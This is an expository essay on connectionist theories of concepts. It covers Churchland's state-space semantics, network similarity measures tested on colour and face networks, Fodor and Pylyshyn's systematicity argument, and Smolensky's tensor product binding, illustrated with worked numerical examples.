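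If concepts are positions in a space, judgements of how similar they are can depend on the distance between them. DOCTOR may prime NURSE more than BUTTER because the system has a shorter distance to move. Robins lie close to the bird prototype and penguins far from it. A theory that treats each concept as an unstructured symbol has to explain these effects by something other than the concepts themselves.

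Fodor could accept these explanations without accepting Churchland's theory of meaning. The layout of a space might explain how quickly we recognise birds even if the concept BIRD gets its content from a causal link to birds. So the findings are evidence that minds use something like an activation space, but they don't settle whether position in that space fixes meaning.

### From axes to neighbours

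The early version of Churchland's theory relied on axes. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, explains that in 1986 Churchland counted two concepts as similar when their absolute positions were close along dimensions relevant to meaning. According to Townsend, some of Churchland's examples from 1989 and 1996 still treated the activity of each hidden unit as the degree to which the input had some property. Fodor and Lepore aimed the argument from dimensions at this version. Churchland replied to them in 1993 and 1996, but he made the most important change in his 1998 paper.

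Churchland holds that a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other points that have content, together with its causal relations to stable, objective features of the environment, and not from its position relative to the axes. This amounts to rejecting step 2 of the argument from dimensions, the demand for shared axes. Similarly, someone with two maps of Scotland, one upside down and half the size of the other, can match the towns without first knowing which way is north on either.

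Churchland imagines two networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, McCoys, Wilsons and Andersons. Each network has four prototypes. Joining them with lines gives a solid with four corners and six edges, or, for more categories, a solid in many dimensions. The two solids sit in different places and at different angles, but they have the same shape, so we can move and turn one until it fits the other. Churchland thinks that in general there will be only one way to do this, so we do not need a common reference point. There are 24 ways to pair the corners of one solid with those of the other. If the six edges all have different lengths, only one pairing makes every edge fit, but if the edges are all equal, every pairing works. His claim therefore depends on the shapes being irregular, which becomes more likely as the number of concepts grows.

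The shape of the solid cannot determine content by itself. A network for sorting wines might have four prototypes at the same distances from one another without having a concept of the Hatfields. Churchland's second condition excludes this case, because wines, not Hatfields, cause the wine network's vectors. But the condition also brings back a question that Fodor and Lepore had asked about the dimensions. If a point represents the Hatfields because of its causal link to them, what does its position contribute?

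One answer is that position captures how a person thinks of a thing. Two people can have concepts with causal links to the same thing and still conceive of it differently. In Churchland's example, as Calvo Garzon reports it, Isaac Newton thought of light as a stream of particles and Christiaan Huygens thought of it as a train of waves. The example made Churchland unsure whether matching layouts are necessary for sharing a concept or only sufficient. If Newton and Huygens shared the concept of light, the causal link to light seems to be what they had in common, which is close to Fodor's view. If they did not share it, it is hard to see what they disagreed about.

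Churchland also extended the idea from single concepts to sentences. The networks that Elman trained on sentences take in one word at a time and feed the hidden layer's previous activity back in with each new word, which gives them a short memory. Each word moves the hidden layer to a new point, so a sentence traces a path, or trajectory. The paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" look much alike. Churchland proposed that two networks have the same conceptual organisation if and only if we can rotate, shift or reflect one network's family of typical paths to coincide perfectly with the other's, pairing the paths by the sensory inputs that produce them.

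Churchland believed this gave him a criterion for accurate translation between two minds. He was taking on one of the traditional tasks of a theory of meaning, although Fodor and Lepore had guessed that he would drop those tasks. He returned to translation in *Neurosemantics* (Churchland 2007), an essay first published in 2001. There he identifies concepts with points, regions or trajectories in neuronal activation spaces that matter to how the system works. He asks how to map one person's concepts onto another's while preserving their meaning, and accepts that his theory's plausibility depends partly on the answer.

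No two people are likely to have layouts that match perfectly. Churchland says in *Neurophilosophy at Work* that no two normal human beings compute exactly the same function. He therefore needs a measure of how closely two layouts match, and in 1998 he relied on the one Laakso and Cottrell had devised.

### Measuring the match between two networks

Laakso and Cottrell agree with Fodor and Lepore that, on Churchland's theory, a representation's meaning depends on its relations to the others. They deny that we could never find out whether two networks have the same relations. They considered using cluster analysis, which joins the closest points first, then the closest groups, until it has built a tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done this for NETtalk, and their tree grouped the hard "c" with "k". We can lay two such trees side by side and see whether they look alike, but Laakso and Cottrell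 knew of no accepted way to put a number on the resemblance. Their own measure has four steps:

1. Present the same m stimuli to both networks and record the hidden-layer vector that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each network, calculate the Euclidean distance between every pair of vectors. For m stimuli there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Write the two lists of distances in the same order, so that the distance between stimuli A and B has the same place in both.
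4. Calculate the correlation between the lists. It is 1 if the distances in one list rise in exact proportion to the increases in the other, about 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one list tends to fall where the other rises.

Suppose one network has two hidden units and represents A, B and C as the points (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8). Another has three hidden units and represents them as (0, 0, 0), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 4). We cannot subtract a vector with three numbers from a vector with two, but we can compare the distances between points in one network with the corresponding distances in the other.

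| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 3 |
| B and C | 5 | 3 |
| A and C | 10 | 6 |

The average distance is 6.67 in the first network and 4 in the second. Subtracting the averages leaves −1.67, −1.67 and 3.33 in the first, and −1, −1 and 2 in the second. Each number in the first list is five-thirds of the matching number in the second, so the correlation is exactly 1.

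Shifting, rotating or reflecting all of a network's points together doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't affect the result. Doubling every distance doesn't affect it either, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The measure avoids the argument from dimensions because the networks can have different numbers of units and nobody has to know what any unit stands for.

Churchland's 1998 paper also gave his own formula, which compares the edges of the two solids. For each edge, we divide the difference between its lengths in the two networks by their sum, then average the results and subtract that average from 1. For A, B and C, this gives 2/8, 2/8 and 4/16, which average 0.25, so the similarity is only 0.75. The formula counts a difference in overall size as a difference in content, while Laakso and Cottrell's measure does not. Townsend compared the two methods on his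 own networks and on simple shapes and found that they can disagree. He preferred Laakso and Cottrell's because it responds better to the arrangement of the points.

A correlation of 1 does not guarantee that two layouts have the same shape. In the example, A, B and C lie on a straight line in both networks. But three points at distances of 4, 4 and 5 form a triangle, and those distances also correlate perfectly with 5, 5 and 10, which put the points on a line, because each list has two equal distances and a larger third. With hundreds of stimuli, a perfect correlation between different shapes is unlikely, but the measure is still looser than Churchland's requirement that the two layouts coincide.

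The measure also assumes that we can label each point with the stimulus that produced it. Otherwise we would not know which distances in the two lists to pair. This is easy for artificial networks, since the experimenter supplies the inputs. But the labels make the comparison depend on causal relations as well as geometry, because saying that colour sample 212 produced both a point in your space and a point in mine appeals to a causal link between the sample and those points. Churchland can accept this, since he made causal relations part of his theory.

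### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They had 627 samples, so each network yielded 196,251 distances between pairs. The original data recorded how much light each sample reflected at 61 wavelengths. In the first experiment, they kept 12 of these readings and presented the samples in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of four different species.

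| Encoding | Input units | What the network received |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Each reading as a number between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | Each reading as eight binary digits |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627 |

The sequential encoding represented each sample by its number in a list rather than by how it reflected light. The list was in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, so the number was still a good clue to the category. But samples that were close in the encoding were not always close in the list. Samples 244 and 345 were equally close to sample 245, because each differed from it in only one digit, by the same amount.

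For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. The hidden layers of networks with the same encoding always correlated above 0.87. Across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, the correlations were all above 0.8. The trees for the hidden layers grouped the colours much as people do, although the trees for the inputs mixed greens with other colours.

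The results across encodings are less striking when we compare them with the inputs. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the four encodings to differ greatly, but three were already correlated before any network processed them.

| Encodings compared | Correlation between inputs | Correlation between hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Real and Gaussian | Nearly 1 | Above 0.8 |
| Binary with real or Gaussian | About 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
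| Sequential with any other | Close to 0 | Somewhat lower |

The agreement between real and Gaussian networks is therefore unsurprising, since their inputs were almost the same. The binary networks are better evidence, because training made them more similar to the other networks than their inputs had been. Only the sequential networks had substantially different inputs, and they agreed least with the rest.

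In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. They used two encodings, a fuller version of the real one with all 61 readings and a variation on the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. Ten more networks for each encoding, all with five hidden units but different starting weights, gave similar figures. The hidden layers correlated with the inputs at only about 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so they were not simply copying the inputs.

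Between the two encodings, however, the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was most likely because they had trained the networks less. In the first experiment, training could run for 10,000 rounds and stopped early only if the error had gone without improving for as many rounds as it had taken to reach its lowest point. In the second, training could stop at any time after 500 rounds if the error had not fallen for 50. They may be right, but the same short training produced a correlation of 0.934 between networks that shared an encoding. Their explanation therefore holds only if agreement across encodings takes much longer to develop than agreement within one, and the second experiment did not test that.

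The layouts may also really have been different. A network that receives only list numbers can't learn which colours reflect similar light, so it has little reason to arrange them as a network with light readings does. In that case the measure was right to give 0.3, but the result counts against the idea that creatures who sort the world into the same categories will have similar concepts whatever their senses. On Churchland's theory, two such creatures could agree about the colour of every sample and still mean different things by "red".

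The agreement between networks of different sizes is the strongest part of the case. Calvo Garzon points out that, besides complaining that nobody could measure similarity, Fodor and Lepore held that the conditions for it would never be met in practice, because no two brains have the same number of neurons connected in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell's networks differed in these respects, and those with the same inputs still came very close to meeting the conditions.

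In their 2000 journal article, they kept the method and reported similar experiments. According to Townsend, they found correlations above 0.9 for networks with the same encoding, whereas the conference paper had given 0.87 as the lower limit. They also explained the measure with a small example, which Calvo Garzon reproduces. A network with one hidden unit places three things at 0, 50 and 100, and a network with two hidden units places them at (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances between them are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second, so the correlation is about 0.91. Townsend repeated the full set of colour experiments and got similar results.

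### Townsend's extension

A single correlation across all the stimuli mixes two kinds of agreement. Two networks may group the same samples together, and they may also place the same categories close to each other. Churchland's theory requires the second kind of agreement, because he claims that the distances between prototypes reflect how similar the categories are.

An invented case shows how much the two correlations can differ. Two networks each represent three categories, A, B and C, with two samples per category. In both networks, samples within a category are 1 apart. In the first network, samples from A and B are 9 apart, those from A and C are 10 apart, and those from B and C are 11 apart. In the second, these distances are 9, 12 and 9. The correlation between the two sets of three distances is zero, so there is no linear agreement between the networks in how similar the categories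 are to one another. But the correlation across all 15 pairs of samples is about 0.92, because both networks put members of the same category close together.

Townsend therefore calculated three correlations for each pair of networks. The first used all the points, as Laakso and Cottrell had done. The second used only the distances between prototypes. The third used the distances between points within each category, averaged over the categories. He trained networks to name the person in a photograph, using two collections: CAFE, with eight pictures each of ten people, and Yale, with eleven pictures each of fifteen people. For each collection he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 smaller ones with 5 to 25. The networks correctly named almost every face in the training set and between 91 and 99 per cent of the faces he had held back.

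| Average correlation | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units | CAFE, 5–25 units | Yale, 5–25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Prototypes only | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Within each person | 0.66 | 0.87 | Below 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks were quite similar by the original measure, but they had little in common beyond grouping photographs of the same person together. They differed in which people they represented as looking alike, though they could still name them correctly. The larger networks matched in this respect too, although nobody had trained them to. Why the number of hidden units makes such a difference is unclear. One possibility is that a larger hidden layer retains more of the resemblances among the photographs themselves, which were the same for all the networks.

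These results are a problem for Churchland because, if the distances between prototypes help determine what the prototypes mean, two small networks can name every face correctly and still have quite different concepts of the people they name. He could accept this and reply that success at a simple naming task is weak evidence of a shared concept. A person who recognises her neighbour can also say whom he resembles and pick out his brother in a crowd. If a network had to do all this, its prototypes could be arranged in fewer ways.

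Townsend's figures also raise a doubt about the colour experiments, since Laakso and Cottrell used all the points. With 627 samples in five categories of roughly equal size, about a fifth of the pairs come from the same category, enough for clustering to raise the correlation. Townsend's own colour networks suggest that clustering was not the whole explanation. He trained them to judge the hue, saturation or lightness of samples, and networks with the same task arranged their prototypes consistently, in ways that matched how people judge colours to be related. The results for faces were less clear. Townsend identified the people whom one of his networks placed closest together and furthest apart, but could not tell whether human observers would agree.

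Laakso and Cottrell's measure requires both networks to receive the same stimuli. Calvo Garzon objected in 2003 that people acquire the same concepts from different examples, as you and I learnt about dogs from different dogs. Townsend points out that comparing the distances between prototypes also avoids this problem, because two networks can each have a prototype for a category without having received any of the same samples.

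We have to know which of your prototypes to pair with which of mine. In Townsend's networks we can pair them by their output units, because he assigned one unit to each person in the photographs. Pairing human concepts by the words people use, such as your DOG with my DOG because we both say "dog", would assume part of what we wanted to establish. Churchland's idea that irregular shapes fit together in only one way would avoid that assumption. It has had some success with brain scans. Townsend reports that Raizada and Connolly tried every pairing of eight categories between one person's scans and the average of other people's, and that the best fit identified 44 of 48 correctly.

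## The classical argument: distributed representations lack working parts

Suppose that Churchland can match your concepts with mine, so that we know which points in your activation space correspond to my JOHN, LOVES and MARY. He still has to explain how either of us gets from these three concepts to the thought that John loves Mary, and why anyone who can think that thought can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that connectionists have no explanation of their own to offer. Their argument has five steps:

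1. Thought is systematic and productive.
2. The explanation is that complex mental representations contain constituents, and that mental processes respond to how those constituents fit together.
3. Activation patterns, as such, have no constituents.
4. A network can acquire constituents only by implementing a classical symbol system, that is, by serving as the hardware on which one runs.
5. So connectionists either fail to explain thought or explain it by means of the classical theory.

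### What it means to contain a constituent

If you write "John loves Mary" on paper, you have also written "Mary", and you could cut that word out and paste it into another sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim van Gelder turned this observation into a widely accepted test in 1990. Under this test, a complex representation has classical constituents if producing it also produces them. A code word fails the test. If "Q" stands for "John loves Mary", writing "Q" does not put "Mary" on the paper, although anyone who knows the code can work out that Mary is involved.

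Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that when one mental symbol is part of another, some physical relation between brain states corresponds to the relation between part and whole. They also hold that these physical structures cause the thinker's behaviour.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape, and writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it. Because this rule depends only on the expression's form, it works however long P and Q are. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" connected to a node labelled "A", so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. Both machines draw the inference, but the "A and B" node does not contain the "A" node. Only its label contains an "A", and the labels are there for our benefit. Swapping the labels would not change how the network runs, whereas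 changing the symbols on the tape would change what the classical machine writes.

In their view, replacing each node with a pattern over many units makes no difference. A distributed pattern has parts, the activity levels of its units, but a part is a constituent only if it has a meaning of its own. For example, the letter "M" is part of the word "Mary" but doesn't stand for part of Mary.

Some connectionists gave the units meanings, so that the pattern for CUP might include activity in a unit that stands for having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this confuses being part of a definition with being part of a symbol, since "bachelor" means "unmarried man" without containing those words. This reply seems hasty, because the handle unit's activity is part of the CUP pattern and has a meaning. Their better argument is that a collection of meaningful units cannot represent who did what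 to whom.

Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves Mary by activating three units, JOHN-AS-AGENT, LOVES and MARY-AS-PATIENT, where the agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one who is loved. To add that Bill hates Sally, it activates BILL-AS-AGENT, HATES and SALLY-AS-PATIENT. But the same six units would also represent the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because nothing in the set links each patient to a particular verb. This is a problem of binding, which means joining a filler, such as Mary, to a role, such as the person John loves.

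We could add more specific units, such as one for being the agent who loves Mary. But Fodor and Pylyshyn calculate that we would then need about as many units as there are sentences in the language. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even these units would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". We could instead give the units' contents an internal structure, with separate parts for John, for loving and for Mary, but those parts would be constituents.

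### Why implementation would be a defeat

Connectionists could object that they had never rejected structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted that such networks are possible, since any computer can be built out of simple connected units, including one that stores and rearranges symbols. But they denied that such a network would give us a new theory of thinking.

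They compare the brain to the VAX, a computer of the period. A VAX consists of many elements that pass electrical activity to one another and change state at a threshold, much as the units of a neural network do. But to understand how it handles representations, we have to describe the symbols and the operations on them, not the flow of current. They say the same is true of the brain if it is a network that implements a classical system. Psychologists can then keep the classical theory, and connectionists can explain how neurons implement it.

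Some connectionists were content with that role. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite David Touretzky, who used a network to implement the standard facilities of LISP, a programming language for manipulating symbols. Such work matters because it might explain why brain damage usually impairs thinking gradually, while the loss of one component can stop a computer. The role is a defeat only for those who, like Churchland, wanted connectionism to replace the classical theory.

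The dilemma assumes that a network either implements a classical system or lacks structure. But a network could follow the classical rules most of the time and depart from them in ways that only its weights can explain. The classical theory would then be an approximation, useful for many purposes but less accurate than a description of the network. The connectionist Paul Smolensky held a view like this. To rule it out, Fodor and Pylyshyn need to show that thought is too orderly to be explained by a network that only approximates the classical rules.

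### How orderly is thought?

Productivity is the more disputable part of their evidence, because nobody has ever produced an unlimited number of sentences. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, doubted that people have an unlimited capacity. They noted how badly we cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this sentence overloads our memory, and that we have no trouble with sentences like those in the nursery rhyme "This is the house that Jack built", which also pile one relative clause on another. People also do better with difficult sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they have the knowledge but lack the resources to use it. A classical computer can be in the same position, because we can add memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the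 network itself.

Fodor and Pylyshyn set this argument aside, however, because a connectionist can refuse to treat human abilities as unlimited. The argument from systematicity does not need this idealisation, because it concerns which limited sets of abilities people have. They claim that nobody has a "punctate" mind, one that can think, say, seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others.

They extend the claim to animals without language. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They accept that this is an empirical question and say they are "prepared to bet" on the answer. They allow for exceptions, such as an animal that reacts to the shape of a predator as an unanalysed whole.

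Reasoning is systematic too. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". The classical machine uses one rule for both inferences. In a network of labelled nodes, each inference has its own connection, so one could build a mind that draws the conclusion from lists of three or five names but not from lists of two or four, or a mind that draws it only from premises acquired on a particular day of the week.

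A connectionist could reply that brains happen to contain the right pairs of nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that this restates the fact to be explained. They argue that we need a mechanism that ensures that any network that can represent the square above the triangle can also represent the triangle above the square, and the only one they know of is classical architecture.

### The demand for a law

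Fodor and McLaughlin made this requirement stricter in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), their reply to Smolensky's proposals for giving activation vectors a structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they require systematicity to follow from the architecture of the mind with nomic necessity (as a matter of natural law). One can train a network to recognise both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", or only one of them. So if a network is systematic, that is because of how it was trained, not because it is a network.

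Fodor and McLaughlin want to know why human minds are always systematic, so a network that handles every rearrangement of every sentence it has learnt would not be a successful reply. It would show only that networks can be systematic, which they do not deny. Robert Hadley observed that if their analysis of Smolensky's system is correct, it is doubtful whether any existing connectionist system would do better. This may be why Lars Niklasson and van Gelder knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print when they listed a number of models that were supposed to meet the challenge in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994).

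The law may not have to be about architecture alone. Every person grows up in a world where things that love can also be loved, and hears a language in which most names can come before or after the verb. If all networks of a certain type became systematic under those conditions, that would be a lawful regularity, and it would explain why we never meet people with punctate minds. Fodor and McLaughlin could object that this explanation depends on the environment. But that is a reason to reject it only if we already know that systematicity does not depend on the environment, and the examples of John and Mary do not show that.

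### Where the argument meets holism

For systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn require that representations have parts and that a word or concept make "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs. Someone who understands "kicked" and "bucket" may still not understand the idiom "the man kicked the bucket", because the words do not have their usual meanings there. If every phrase were like this, knowing the parts of one sentence would not help with the next.

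Smolensky denied that concepts in a network behave this way. On his early account, the vector for COFFEE in CUP WITH COFFEE differs from the vector for COFFEE in GLASS WITH COFFEE, although the two bear a family resemblance. Werning explains that this is a problem because someone who can think of a cup with coffee and a glass with tea should also be able to think of a cup with tea and a glass with coffee. If coffee has one vector when it goes with cups and another when it goes with glasses, a mind could have the first without the second.

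Inference raises a similar difficulty. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows because "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout. If it stood for a slightly different relation in each premise, we would need some guarantee that the inference was still valid. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that it isn't enough for each relation to be transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but we can't infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris".

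A connectionist has a partial answer. The voltages in a digital computer vary slightly, but its circuits treat every voltage within a certain range as a 1. A network could similarly respond the same way to every vector in a certain region, so that small differences between its COFFEE vectors had no effect on its reasoning. Whether the vectors also have the same meaning depends on one's theory of meaning. An informational atomist can say that they do, provided that each has the right causal link to coffee.

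The variation matters more for Churchland, because on his theory a vector's position helps determine its content. If the vector for COFFEE moves when the cup becomes a glass, its meaning is liable to change. Fodor and Lepore had asked how two people could have the same concept, and the same question now arises about two occurrences of a concept in one person's reasoning. Churchland can identify the concept with a region instead of a point, but he then faces the problem of collateral information again, because he has to say which movements leave the concept unchanged.

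Holism alone does not prevent a network from using the same vector for a concept in every thought. Together, the two arguments count against a network whose vectors shift with context and whose meanings depend on the positions of its vectors. Networks like those Elman trained are open to this objection because the hidden layer's response to each word depends partly on the words before it.

Fodor and Lepore make the connection in a footnote to their 1999 paper. They say that if kinds of content corresponded to kinds of brain state, the same brain state would have to occur in both the thought "that's red" and the thought "I have decided to paint the cat red". Circuits in connectionist networks notoriously fail to meet this condition, and Fodor and Lepore think this is why connectionists have so much trouble with compositionality.

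But they also say in the footnote that there are no known cases in which the brain meets the condition. That is awkward for Fodor, because he and Pylyshyn had said in 1988 that the parts of a mental symbol correspond to real physical structures in the brain. He can reply that the structures need not be physically alike each time, since the 1988 paper allows different physical states to encode the same symbol if they are functionally equivalent. A connectionist can then say the same of the various COFFEE vectors. So the footnote is evidence against connectionism only if connectionist vectors differ in function, and it gives no example of such a difference.

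### Replies to the argument itself

David Chalmers argued in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning rules out too much. If it shows that neural networks cannot be systematic, it applies equally to networks that implement a classical system. It also applies to the brain, which everyone agrees is a neural network, so human thought could not be systematic either.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had explicitly exempted implementation, so this reply does not defeat the dilemma. But Chalmers is right that the exemption needs a justification. In any network, whatever else it implements, one can wire up a node for "John loves Mary" without wiring up one for "Mary loves John". If some networks are systematic nonetheless, the explanation must lie in how their patterns of activity are organised. Fodor and Pylyshyn then have to show that only a classical organisation can make a network systematic. Their examples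 of single labelled nodes cannot show that, so the argument's fourth step still needs support.

Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Matthews both objected in 1997 that classical architecture does not guarantee systematicity either. A classical program, with constituents and rules that respond to them, can recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". For example, its grammar might define a sentence as a subject, a verb and an object, and allow only "John" as the subject and only "Mary" as the object.

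Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation rules out this grammar with an extra assumption, that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that any noun phrase can come before or after the verb. It follows that "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences. The assumption seems true of English, and they cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. But this is a fact about human grammar, and a classical machine could have had a different grammar.

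This reply shows that the demand for a law is no reason to prefer the classical theory, because neither architecture meets it. A more modest version of the argument still holds. A classical theorist can cover every name in the language with one assumption about noun phrases, while someone who uses separate units for JOHN-AS-AGENT and JOHN-AS-PATIENT has to provide for each name individually. That is a good reason to prefer the classical theory to this kind of network, but not to a network with a single JOHN pattern that can fill either role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has yet made a convincing case for a weaker standard that classical systems meet and connectionist systems cannot.

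Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that nobody can define systematicity, the notion on which the debate rests. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that careful definitions of it are either trivial or false. For instance, we might say that anyone who understands a sentence also understands the result of swapping its two noun phrases. But "John weighs ten stone" is a counterexample, since "ten stone weighs John" makes no sense. We could restrict the claim to noun phrases of the same kind. But if two phrases are of the same kind only when swapping them yields a sentence that people understand, the claim is true by definition.

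McLaughlin defended the notion of systematicity in *Systematicity redux* (2009) and restated the original dilemma. He does not need a perfect definition to have something to explain. People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", and a theory that made this a coincidence would be a poor one. Johnson's objection does more damage to the demand for a law, since it is hard to insist that a regularity holds by natural necessity without being able to say what the regularity is. Johnson accepts that connectionists have work to do, but would set them the different task of building networks that can process a language with nested clauses and use a new word as soon as it appears.

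Werning thinks that Fodor wins the dispute, but he identifies a further gap in the argument. Systematicity requires the meaning of a complex representation to depend on the meanings of simpler ones, but it does not obviously require the simpler ones to be physically present in it. "Bachelor" may get its meaning from "unmarried" and "man", but it contains neither word. Werning suggests that Fodor could close the gap by assuming that the content of a state depends only on its causal role, and that its causal role depends only on the causal roles of its constituents and their relations to one another. Anything that contributes to the state's content would then have to be a constituent. But Fodor cannot easily accept the first assumption, because he holds that content comes from links to things outside the mind.

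The claim about causal roles is doubtful too. Someone who knows that "Q" stands for "John loves Mary" can act on "Q" exactly as she would on the sentence, although no part of "Q" means Mary. Fodor could answer that she first has to decode "Q" into words. To refute him, a connectionist would need a network that can work on the code without decoding it first.

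## The distributed reply: structure without separately written parts

A network can work directly on a code for "John loves Mary" only if the code carries information about John, Mary and who loves whom. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, looked for this information within distributed patterns. He proposed that a network's units stand for features finer than the concepts we consciously use, so that COFFEE is a pattern over many units. He thought that a large pattern could contain smaller patterns with meanings of their own, and that this was enough for the smaller patterns to count as constituents.

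### Coffee without the cup

Smolensky's best-known example came from an opponent, Pylyshyn. In a 1984 debate, Pylyshyn suggested that a connectionist could find the representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from the representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky did the subtraction with a handful of invented features and added that realistic features would be even finer-grained.

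| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee, but only coffee in a cup. We could also have started with a can of coffee, which might have left us with dry grounds, or with a coffee tree, which would have left us with beans.

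Smolensky accepted that COFFEE is only approximately a constituent. The pattern for a cup of coffee doesn't divide cleanly into a coffee part and a cup part, because the feature "brown liquid touching porcelain" involves both. The coffee part also changes with context. In a sentence, the context of the word "coffee" is the words around it, whereas in Smolensky's network the context is reflected within the COFFEE pattern itself. He didn't think this was a defect. The network processes the various COFFEE patterns in similar ways because they overlap, and he thought this let them function nearly as a repeated symbol does in a classical system. In his view, Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument applied only to networks that give each concept its own unit.

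Critics see holism returning here because subtraction cannot separate what makes something coffee from what is merely true of coffee in cups. Heat survives the subtraction, even though iced coffee is still coffee. To remove heat from the concept, we would need a way to tell meaning from collateral information, which is what Fodor and Lepore asked for in the case of Nebraska. Keeping only the features that coffee has in every context would perhaps leave nothing, since grounds are not liquid and beans on a tree have no burnt odour. Smolensky more or less concedes this when he says that the patterns have only a family resemblance. If COFFEE is instead the whole family of patterns, its content depends on every setting in which the thinker can represent coffee, and two people who know coffee from different settings have different concepts.

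Adding and subtracting features also fails to distinguish who does what to whom. If the pattern for "John loves Mary" is JOHN plus LOVES plus MARY, then so is the pattern for "Mary loves John", because the order of addition makes no difference. Smolensky still needed a way to bind each person to a role.

### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, supplied one. He had begun the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method has three steps:

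1. Choose a vector for each role, such as the lover, and for each filler, such as John.
2. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result is called their tensor product. Two filler units and two role units give four products, which become the activity levels of four binding units.
3. Add together the tensor products for all the bindings in the thought.

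Suppose the role vectors are LOVER (0.6, 0.8) and LOVED (0.8, −0.6), and the fillers are JOHN (1, 1) and MARY (1, −1). We can write the four products as a matrix with one row for each number in the filler.

| Binding or thought | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Mary as loved | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| **John loves Mary** | (1.4, 0.2) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
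| Mary as lover | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| John as loved | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| **Mary loves John** | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.2, −1.4) |

To find out who the lover is in "John loves Mary", we multiply each row by the LOVER vector, number by number, and add the products. The top row gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, so the result is (1, 1), which is JOHN. Multiplying by LOVED gives 1.12 − 0.12 = 1 and −0.16 − 0.84 = −1, so the result is (1, −1), which is MARY. The same two multiplications applied to the matrix for "Mary loves John" give MARY as the lover and JOHN as the loved.

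No single entry in either matrix stands for John or for Mary. The two matrices have the same top row, so we cannot tell from that row alone who loves whom. The example leaves out the verb, but we could add a third role for the relation, with its own role unit, and bind LOVES to it in the same way.

The multiplication recovers each filler exactly because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0). If they are not at right angles, the fillers interfere. With LOVER at (1, 0) and LOVED at (0.6, 0.8), multiplying "John loves Mary" by LOVER returns (1.6, 0.4), which is JOHN plus 0.6 of MARY. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead removes the interference and returns exactly (1, 1), the vector for JOHN. Smolensky proves that such an exact procedure exists as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many role units as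 there are roles in the thought.

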